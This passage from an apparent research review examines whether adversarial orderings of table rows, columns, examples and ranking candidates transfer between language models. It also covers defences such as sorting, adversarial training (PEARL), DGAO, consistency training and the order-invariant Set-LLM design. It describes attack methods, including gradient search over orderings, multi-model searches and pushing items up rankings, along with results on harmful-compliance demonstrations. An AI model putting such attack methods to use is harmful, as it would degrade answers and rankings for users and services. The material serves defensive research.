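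A rank correlation also reveals little about the single worst order, which is the one an attacker wants. With $d$ for the difference between an order's ranks on the two models, the correlation over $n$ orders is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose two models have the same worst order out of 24 but rank the other 23 independently. The shared order adds nothing to the sum of squared rank differences, and the other 23 add 2,024 on average, so the expected Spearman correlation is $1 - 12{,}144/13{,}800$, or 0.12. The worst order for one model would also be the worst for the other, even though the correlation would look like almost no agreement.

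Lu and colleagues were looking for good orders, and they used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are very different from current models. When an order failed, the model usually gave most inputs the same label. Current models may fail in other ways, and their rankings of orders could agree with each other either more or less closely. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison on newer models.

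### Reusing an ordering on different data

In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the data. They found the best order of eight worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and applied it to MATH, a set of harder ones, and vice versa. The table gives the average accuracy of nine open models, in percent:

| Test questions | Random orderings | Best ordering for this dataset | Best ordering for the other dataset |
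|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
| MATH | 14.8 | 18.8 | 14.5 |

An ordering chosen on one dataset was no better than a random one on the other. The two datasets use different examples, so to apply "the same ordering" to both, Li and colleagues sort each set alphabetically and then rearrange both in the same way, for instance by moving the fifth example to the front. The fifth example in one list has nothing in common with the fifth in the other, so it is unsurprising that the benefit didn't carry over.

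This means that a row permutation that harms a model's performance on one table will probably do no more harm on an unrelated table than a random shuffle would. The result is only weak evidence about whether an ordering that harms one model also harms another given the same table, because each row then keeps its content and its relation to the question.

### Position effects that models share

An ordering can harm two models that respond differently to its details, as long as both neglect the same part of the prompt. The best evidence for such a shared weakness comes from *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, in which Chen and colleagues asked models for the majority label among 2,000 short items. They compared four arrangements, and over half of the models did worst when the items with the majority label were in the middle of the list. If the models shared no weakness, only about a quarter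 would be expected to do worst with any given arrangement. Still, no arrangement was the worst for every model.

Some of the agreement may come from how models work through a long list. The team read all 222 reasoning traces that led to a wrong answer, from four models by three developers. In 72 percent of them, the model mainly went through consecutive items from the start, and it typically stopped within the first 200. If a block of minority items comes first, a model that stops early processes only minority items. An ordering that exploits this on one model should work on any other model that does the same.

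This habit may matter little for tables, because a typical table in the ATP study has about ten rows and the traces mentioned nearly every item even in lists of 100 or 200. Order still had a visible effect with 100 items, but the gap between arrangements tended to widen as lists grew and as the two labels became more evenly balanced.

The exact order within each block seems to matter much less than where the blocks are. For three models and two of the tasks, the team reshuffled the items inside each block 50 times while keeping the labels in the same places. Accuracy with the original order never differed significantly from accuracy with the reshuffled orders. Coarse patterns such as "majority in the middle" are therefore more likely to transfer between models than precise sequences. A gradient search on one model might well find a precise sequence, and part of its harm could depend on details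 that affect only that model.

The same three models also differ in ways that affect the choice of ordering. Chen and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each item contributed to the answer. Items near the end had the most weight in two Gemma 4 models, while items at the start had the most in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Much of the middle had relatively little weight in all three. Qwen's accuracy was near zero with the majority either last or in the middle, but both Gemma models were more accurate with the majority last than in the middle. An attacker who tested only Qwen would not learn that putting the majority in the middle does more harm to the Gemma models.

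*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports similar agreement between models on a different task. The study mixes benign worked examples with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then measures how often the model complies with such requests. In every tested model except GPT-OSS-20B, the harmful examples had the most influence at the end of the list and the least at the start or in the middle. Moving them from the start to the end raised compliance by 35 points in Gemma-4-31B-IT, but by only about 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. GPT-OSS-20B was robust to every placement.

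In that study, the last examples had the most influence, whereas the models that counted labels generally did best when the majority came first. Models may therefore share a position effect on one task and the opposite effect on another. An attacker would need to know which effect applies to the task.

The evidence on rankings comes from too few models to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in *Ranked by Position*, but they showed which slots favour a candidate only for Llama-3.2-3B on film data, and they did not try any model's orderings on another. When trained on books instead of films, the Llama model was about twice as sensitive to slot, with an irrelevant candidate's average rank varying by 6.6 places rather than 3.1. They don't report whether the best slots were the same. Moving one candidate through all 25 slots in 300 lists, on all eight models, would take 60,000 rankings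 and show whether the models favour the same slots. Their code is public, so another team could do this.

Tables give another reason to expect some transfer between models. Nearly all current chatbots use a causal mask, which probably adds to the harm from moving columns and may be why reversing the columns harmed all twelve models. If so, a harmful column order would be more likely to transfer than a harmful row order, though nobody seems to have tested either.

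### Comparison with adversarial strings

Researchers know more about transfer for adversarial strings, sequences of tokens that an attacker adds to a prompt. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that these strings transfer unevenly between models. Strings found on a Llama model worked better on a Qwen model than the other way round. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report that, within a family, strings transferred better between models with more similar internal representations, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families the correlation was −0.34, so similarity did not predict more transfer there. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks optimised on small open models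 did not transfer to GPT-5. A string tuned token by token for one model may split into different tokens on another. Orderings avoid this obstacle because they refer to whole items, so two models with different tokenizers can receive exactly the same ordering. But results on strings are only a loose guide to orderings, which also give the attacker much less freedom because every item has to stay in the prompt unchanged.

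### A proper test

A direct test needs a matrix with the source models, on which the search runs, down the side and the target models, which answer the questions, across the top. The steps are:

1. Choose models from at least two families and one set of tables and questions.
2. Run the gradient search on each model and save the final ordering of every table.
3. Write out each saved ordering as text, give it to every model, and score the answers.
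4. Score every model on several random shuffles of the same tables.

Dong and colleagues' published results fill in only part of this matrix. For three of their models on WTQ, the scores are:

| Ordering | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Found on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | ? | ? |
| Found on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ? | 0.12 | ? |
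| Found on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ? | ? | 0.26 |

The two unknown scores between the Qwen models would measure transfer within a family, and the other four would measure it across families. With all ten open models, the matrix has 90 unknown scores. Filling them in for WTQ would take about 55,000 answers. It would require no new gradient search if the team kept its orderings.

Each unknown score can then become a transfer ratio, using three scores from the same target model:

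$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{random}-\text{transferred}}{\text{random}-\text{white-box}}$$

"Random" is the score on shuffled tables, "transferred" the score on orderings found on the source model, and "white-box" the score on orderings found on the target itself. If these are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20, the ratio is (0.30 − 0.28)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2, so the transferred orderings do a fifth of the extra harm that orderings found on the target do. A ratio of 0 means the transferred orderings do as much harm as a shuffle, and a negative ratio means they do less. The ratio can exceed 1 if the search on the target gets stuck at orderings less harmful than the transferred ones.

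Leaving out the random baseline would make transfer look much stronger. If the target scored 0.45 on the original tables, the transferred orderings would cause 68 percent of the possible drop (0.17 of 0.25), but random shuffles would cause 60 percent. Li and colleagues' cross-dataset results have the same problem. They report an average transfer ratio of 0.80, apparently the transferred ordering's accuracy divided by the best ordering's accuracy. By that formula, their random orderings would get about 0.81.

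A ratio as low as 0.2 would be hard to measure on one dataset. If the difference between a target's scores on the two kinds of ordering has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, the average difference over the roughly 614 questions in WTQ has a standard error of 0.016, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. Pooling all three of Dong and colleagues' datasets gives about 2,160 questions and lowers the standard error to about 0.009, which is barely low enough to tell 0.02 from zero.

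A first step that takes less compute would be to repeat Lu and colleagues' comparison with table columns. A typical TATQA table has 24 column orders, so a tester could compute the loss for every order on each model. With 800 questions, this takes about 19,200 forward passes per model. The tester could then compute the rank correlation between two models for each question. Averaging these correlations over all the questions would reduce the chance variation from about 0.2 to around 0.01.

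The correlation also gives a rough forecast of transfer. Suppose the losses of two models over random orderings are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. An ordering that is three standard deviations worse than average on the source will then be, on average, $3\rho$ standard deviations worse on the target. At a correlation of 0.05, that is 0.15 standard deviations, hardly worse than a typical random ordering. At 0.5, it is 1.5 standard deviations, which about 7 percent of random orderings reach. The forecast could fail for the orderings a gradient search finds, because they may be far more extreme than anything in a random sample.

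The test should also include orderings found on several models at once, since an attacker could use them to avoid relying on one model's quirks. The search can use the same pair of parameter matrices to rearrange each model's own embeddings of the table, and maximise the average of the models' losses. These orderings would add rows to the matrix of results, and would have to be tested on models the search did not use.

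## Training and architectures that reduce order dependence

### Sorting the items first

The easiest defence is to sort the items by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, before building the prompt. This requires no change to the model. Every ordering an attacker submits then produces the same prompt, so a search over orderings cannot find one that does more harm than another.

Sorting the inputs stops an attacker from choosing their order, but the model still favours some positions, and the sorting rule now decides which items get them. If a service sorts products by title, a seller can rename a product to move it. The rule can also produce a bad order for everyone. On questions about tables, a random shuffle did roughly half as much damage as Dong and colleagues' gradient search, and sorting columns alphabetically might break a table's conventions as thoroughly as a shuffle does. Li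 and colleagues sorted the worked examples in classification tasks by label and then alphabetically, as a fixed starting point for their measurements. Used as a defence, that rule would put all the examples of one label together, and in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* changing where such blocks appeared in very long lists changed accuracy by 40 points or more.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, came closest to measuring what sorting does. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text, and 75 four-option questions about pictures. They left the options in place but changed the position IDs, the attention mask or both to match a fixed order based on the options' content. With both changes, the model computes almost exactly what it would compute from a sorted list. They ran each question in all 24 orders:

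| Position IDs | Attention mask | Same answer in every order | Mean accuracy | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 49.3% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| sorted | original | 20.0% | 28.7% | 6.7% |
| original | sorted | 26.7% | 30.2% | 9.3% |
| sorted | sorted | 96.0% | 32.4% | 30.7% |

With both changes, the model almost always gave the same answer in every order. Mean accuracy fell by 6.5 points, but that is only about five questions out of 75 and may be due to chance. The sorted order is one of the 24 orders, and there is no reason to expect it to be a good one. Either change alone made the model less consistent than no change, probably because the position IDs and the mask then implied different orders.

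*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) also sorts the items inside the model, without retraining it, and lets every item attend to every other. If the sorted order is A, B, C, the model processes A's tokens as though the list ran B, C, A, and B's tokens as though it ran C, A, B, so each item comes last when the model computes its vectors. The model processes the question after the list with the items in the order A, B, C. An earlier method, PINE, sorts the items afresh in every layer and attention head, according to how strongly they attend to one another. Those scores are often so close that they round to the same 16-bit number, and the original order can then break the tie. Yoon and colleagues found that RoToR outperformed PINE even with simple alphabetical sorting.

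Some lists contain an item that cannot move, such as "none of the above". For these, Yoon and colleagues run the ordinary model as well as the sorted one and take the more confident answer, with a bonus of 0.2 for the ordinary model. This makes the system partly vulnerable to the attack again, because an ordering that makes the ordinary model confidently wrong can cause its answer to be chosen.

### Training against a proposal network

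Training can reduce the bias itself. In *PEARL*, Chen and colleagues set up training as a game between the language model and the proposal network, P-Net. With $\theta$ for the language model's weights and $\phi$ for P-Net's, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\theta}(\Pi) - \beta\,h(\Pi)\right]$$

where $\Pi$ is the ordering that P-Net samples and $\beta h(\Pi)$ is the entropy penalty. Training alternates between two steps:

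1. P-Net proposes an ordering for each prompt, and a gradient step on $\phi$ raises the objective. This step can repeat several times.
2. A gradient step on $\theta$ lowers the language model's loss on the proposed orderings.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the orders in the training data, and that average can be low even if the loss is very high for a few orders. The game focuses training on those orders. The team discards P-Net after training, so the language model runs at its normal speed.

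Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on four tasks outside its training set, trying every ordering of every prompt. Scores measure the overlap with the reference answer, out of 100:

| Training | Two examples: average | Worst | Three: average | Worst | Four: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled examples | 57.5 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
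| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four examples, PEARL raises worst-case performance by 9.0 points and average performance by 3.4. Reshuffling the examples at every training step raises the worst case by only 1.2 points, so training on hard orderings seems to matter much more than training on many different ones. On four other open models, PEARL raises the four-example worst case by 6 to 12 points.

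Training with P-Net does not guarantee that a model will handle every ordering well. With four examples, the worst ordering still scores 23.5 points below the average, because nothing in the model forces it to give the same answer for two orderings. Training lowers the loss only on the orderings that P-Net proposes, and P-Net can miss the worst one. A new prompt may also have weaknesses that were absent from the training prompts.

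The gap persists on longer lists of 8 to 64 examples, where the trained model's worst-case scores were between 26 and 30, compared with 19 to 21 after ordinary training. Even eight examples have too many orderings to try them all on every prompt, so the true worst-case scores are probably lower. An attacker could also run a new gradient search on the finished model, but no published test seems to have tried a search like ATP on a model trained this way.

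Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler experiment, where they trained a small network from scratch to infer a linear function from worked examples whose order carries no information. With five examples, PEARL cut the average error from 1.28 to 0.87 and the worst-order error from 5.03 to 1.33. A fully order-independent model would have had equal average and worst-order errors.

### Rewarding correct answers in many orders

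A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. Chu and colleagues found a tendency towards this when they fine-tuned three small models on eight shuffled copies of each question. Compared with fine-tuning on a single copy, the answers usually became more consistent, but accuracy fell in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

Their alternative, published in May 2026, is *Dual Group Advantage Optimization* (DGAO). It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model answers each question in eight orderings, and each answer earns a reward $R$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With $R_g$ for the average reward over the eight orderings and $b$ for the average over all questions in the batch, the training signal for one answer is, before a final rescaling,

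$$A = \alpha\,(R_g - b) + (1-\alpha)\,(R - R_g)$$

The first term favours questions that the model gets right in most orderings. The second favours correct answers over wrong ones to the same question. But Chu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and at that value $R_g$ cancels out:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(R - b)$$

A correct answer therefore gets the same signal whether the model succeeded or failed on the other seven orderings. In effect, the method rewards correct answers across many orderings, with no separate bonus for stability. It still differs from GRPO, a common method that compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. GRPO gets no signal from a question the model answers correctly in all eight orderings, whereas this method reinforces all eight answers.

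The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent. Consistency is the average share of the eight orderings that produce the most common answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy: single copies | Shuffled copies | DGAO | Consistency: single copies | Shuffled copies | DGAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (documents) | 58.7 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 84.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (documents) | 73.7 | 58.1 | 75.4 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
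| GSM8K (maths) | 22.9 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |

DGAO raised accuracy in all 15 combinations and consistency in 14. The gains in consistency are small, at most 3.5 points, and were measured on eight random orderings per question, which give little evidence of what a search would find. Prompting Llama-3.2-3B to ignore the order of the text changed accuracy and consistency by less than 0.4 points.

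### Defences for rankings

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang and colleagues tested defences against a search that tries 50 random orderings to push a chosen item into the top five. The table covers Llama-3.2-3B on film data. Ranking quality is measured by nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top and has a maximum of 1.

| Defence | Targets newly promoted | Ranking quality | Model runs per list |
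|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 0.829 | 1 |
| Instructions to ignore order | 12.0–13.0% | not reported | 1 |
| Shuffled training data | 11.7% | 0.849 | 1 |
| Consistency training | 0.7% | 0.777 | 1 |
| Invariant architecture | 0.0% | 0.784 | 1 |
| Scoring each candidate alone | 0.0% | 0.763 | 25 |
| Averaging over 20 orders | about 0% (inferred) | 0.848 | 20 |

None of the five instruction styles tested, from a plain request to a list of rules, reduced the attack's success. Shuffling the training data improved the rankings but barely made them more resistant to the attack. Similarly, shuffling barely improved the worst case in the *PEARL* experiments.

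Consistency training adds a direct penalty for order dependence. The model scores the same candidates in two random orders, and a softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two results, matched up by candidate, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{rank}} + \text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$$

The penalty is zero only if every candidate gets the same probability in both orders. Unlike the reward in DGAO, it penalizes order dependence even when both rankings are equally good. The resulting invariance is only approximate, because training samples only a few orders and the finished model's output can still change under others.

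Averaging over 20 orders keeps the ranking quality high and needs no retraining, but it takes 20 times as much computation per request. Zhang and colleagues inferred its near-zero exposure from how averaged scores behave and did not rerun the attack.

The cost in quality depends on the data:

| Domain | Quality: no defence | Consistency training | Invariant | Promoted: no defence | Consistency training | Invariant |
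|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.829 | 0.777 | 0.784 | 12.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Books | 0.618 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 48.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Fashion | 0.449 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 29.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

On books, the invariant architecture loses 17 percent of the ranking quality, compared with 5 or 6 percent in the other two domains. The reason is unclear, but the ordinary model can't be gaining from where the relevant items appear, because the team put them at random positions. A company ranking books might reasonably prefer consistency training, which keeps more of the quality and still removes 86 percent of the exposure.

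The invariant architecture comes from *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) by Bito, Ren and He. It aims for *equivariance*, meaning that each candidate keeps its score wherever it appears in the list. The design changes both the attention mask and the position IDs, and an appendix to *Ranked by Position* tests each change separately on the film data. Changing only the mask left 7.0 percent of targets open to promotion, changing only the position IDs left 9.0 percent, and changing both left none.

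Order therefore reaches the model through both the causal mask and the position information, and removing one leaves the other. It is uncertain which matters more, because 7 and 9 percent of 300 lists are 21 and 27 targets, a difference that could easily be chance. A T5 encoder, which has position information but no causal mask, left 5.7 percent of targets open. These partial changes reduced the exposure, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' test each change alone made results worse. A likely reason is that the rerankers were fine-tuned and LLaVA was not.

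### Set-LLM and exact invariance

Set-LLM, which Egressy and Stühmer designed for prompts that mix ordinary text with sets of items, closes both channels. In a table with the rows "Lima, 10" and "Quito, 2", each row has three tokens, and Set-LLM gives both rows the same position IDs, such as 0, 1 and 2. The tokens keep their order within a row, but neither row comes first. The question's position IDs do not depend on the order of the rows.

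Shared positions alone are not enough if all the tokens can attend to one another. The table "Lima, 2" and "Quito, 10" contains the same six tokens with the same position IDs, so the model could not tell the two tables apart. Set-LLM therefore also hides the members of a set from one another. For two items of two tokens each, followed by one question token, the mask is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0&1\\1&1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

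The *10* can now attend to *Lima* but not to *Quito*, which ties the number to its city. Unlike a causal mask, this mask lets the items attend to the question that follows them, so information can pass from one item to another through the question, one layer later.

Swapping the two items doesn't change the model's answer. The swap moves their tokens, but each token keeps its embedding, its position ID and the set of tokens it can attend to. Attention takes a weighted sum over that set, which is the same in any order. Each token therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The answer depends on the resulting vectors and not on their order. Egressy and Stühmer prove this invariance for any permutation of the members of a set.

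The table gives the accuracy they measured for each version of Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, after fine-tuning. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in every order.

| Position IDs | Attention mask | Average over orders | Every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | causal | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| none | causal | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| none | two-way | 32.1% | 32.1% |
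| shared | two-way | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| shared | two-way, options hidden from one another | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The two accuracies in the second row still differ by 21 points without position IDs, which confirms that the causal mask alone conveys order. The model in the third row ignores all word order, so it is invariant but understands text poorly. Set-LLM, in the last row, matches or beats the ordinary model even on the average order.

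Egressy and Stühmer repeated the comparison on five models and four datasets after giving the models some extra training on general instructions. Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in all 20 cases under the every-order standard and in 18 of 20 when results were averaged over orders. It beat a majority vote over the orderings in 16 cases, and that vote takes 24 runs for a question with four options.

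The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned separately for each dataset. The design also does not fully protect tables from reordering, because it accepts sets of token sequences. A table's rows can form a set, but the cells within each row remain an ordered sequence. Column order would still matter, and in Dong and colleagues' tests, reordering columns did more damage than reordering rows. Protecting against both would require sets within sets and some way to tie each cell to its column's header.

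Without fine-tuning, this kind of change usually lowers accuracy. Cheng and colleagues applied shared positions and hidden neighbours to three unmodified multimodal models in eight test settings. Answers became more consistent in all 24 combinations of model and setting, but average accuracy fell in 18 of them. To recover it, they trained each modified model to reproduce the original model's probabilities on a single order. Averaged over the test settings, the share of questions answered correctly in every order was 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points higher with this training than with fine-tuning on the correct answers.

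An attention mask gives order invariance as long as it treats all the items alike, so the items don't have to be hidden from one another. Cheng and colleagues treated a picture and its question as two items that could come in either order, and found that hiding each from the other hurt performance a lot. Letting each attend to the other raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one dataset from 56.5 to 79.9 percent.

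### Rounding errors

The proof of invariance assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Reordering the items changes the order of such additions, and the small rounding differences can grow from layer to layer.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on the 75 LLaVA questions. With shared positions, hidden neighbours and bfloat16, the model gave the same answer in every order on 93.3 percent of questions. This rose to 100 percent with 32-bit numbers, and also with bfloat16 when the terms were always added in the same order. The unmodified model stayed below 50 percent at either precision. Egressy and Stühmer ran all their evaluations in 32-bit precision, which is slower. Rounding might also explain why the invariant reranker still allowed one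 promotion among 300 fashion lists.

### What invariance does to the search

For a model that is exactly invariant, every hard ordering has the same loss:

$$L(P_1) = L(P_2) = \dots = L(P_{n!})$$

An order-invariant model has no worst ordering, but a gradient search may still appear to succeed because the model's loss can be higher on blended embeddings than on any real ordering. In the earlier two-item example, the loss was $1+0.2t+7.6\,t(1-t)$. Invariance removes the term $0.2t$, which was the only difference between the two real orders, so both now have a loss of 1.0. The loss still rises to 2.9 at the even blend, and that whole increase is rounding gap. A tester who reported only the loss on the soft ordering would wrongly conclude that the model was vulnerable.

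An order-invariant model can still make errors, and it will make the same errors in every order. On the film data, the invariant reranker placed 15.7 percent of the attacker's targets in the top five regardless of their position in the input. Invariance also does not prevent attacks that edit the items' text.

Only someone who runs the model can change its attention mask and position IDs. A customer of a closed service can sort the items before sending them, or pay to run several orderings and combine the answers.

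### Can an ordinary model learn to sort its input?

An ordinary decoder-only model could in principle become invariant to input order by sorting the items internally and then working from the sorted list. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified decoder-only model, given a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, cannot write the original list into a block of its internal vectors. This task should be easier than sorting, since the model does not have to work out the right order.

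The proof uses the causal mask. Suppose the original list is *a, b* and it arrives as *b, a*. The restored list must occupy two consecutive slots, and the last two available are those of the input list itself. The first of these slots can attend to *b* but not to *a*, which comes later, so it cannot hold *a*. Undoing any shuffle that changes the order requires moving at least one item to an earlier slot. The mask blocks this movement in every layer, so adding layers does not help.

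The theorem covers a model made only of attention layers, with a simple position encoding and nothing after the list. Real models also have layers that process each token separately, but these move no information between tokens, so they would probably not change the result. Adding blank tokens after the list does change the result. Alur and colleagues show that two attention layers can then do the task, because the blanks can attend to the whole list and hold the sorted copy. Removing the causal mask also works. In a small experiment with ten items, the same model did no better than guessing with the mask and was almost perfect without it.

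The theorem still allows a model to be invariant without a sorted copy if it combines the items in a way that ignores their order, as Set-LLM does. Amit cites earlier work on sets showing that one can build any order-independent function by processing each item in the same way and combining the results symmetrically. The theorem also does not limit the kind of partial robustness that PEARL and consistency training produce.

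Most real prompts also put a question after the list, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Both provide tokens that could serve as the blank space. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them. All 18 models in Paruchuri and colleagues' audit still changed some of their answers when the order changed.
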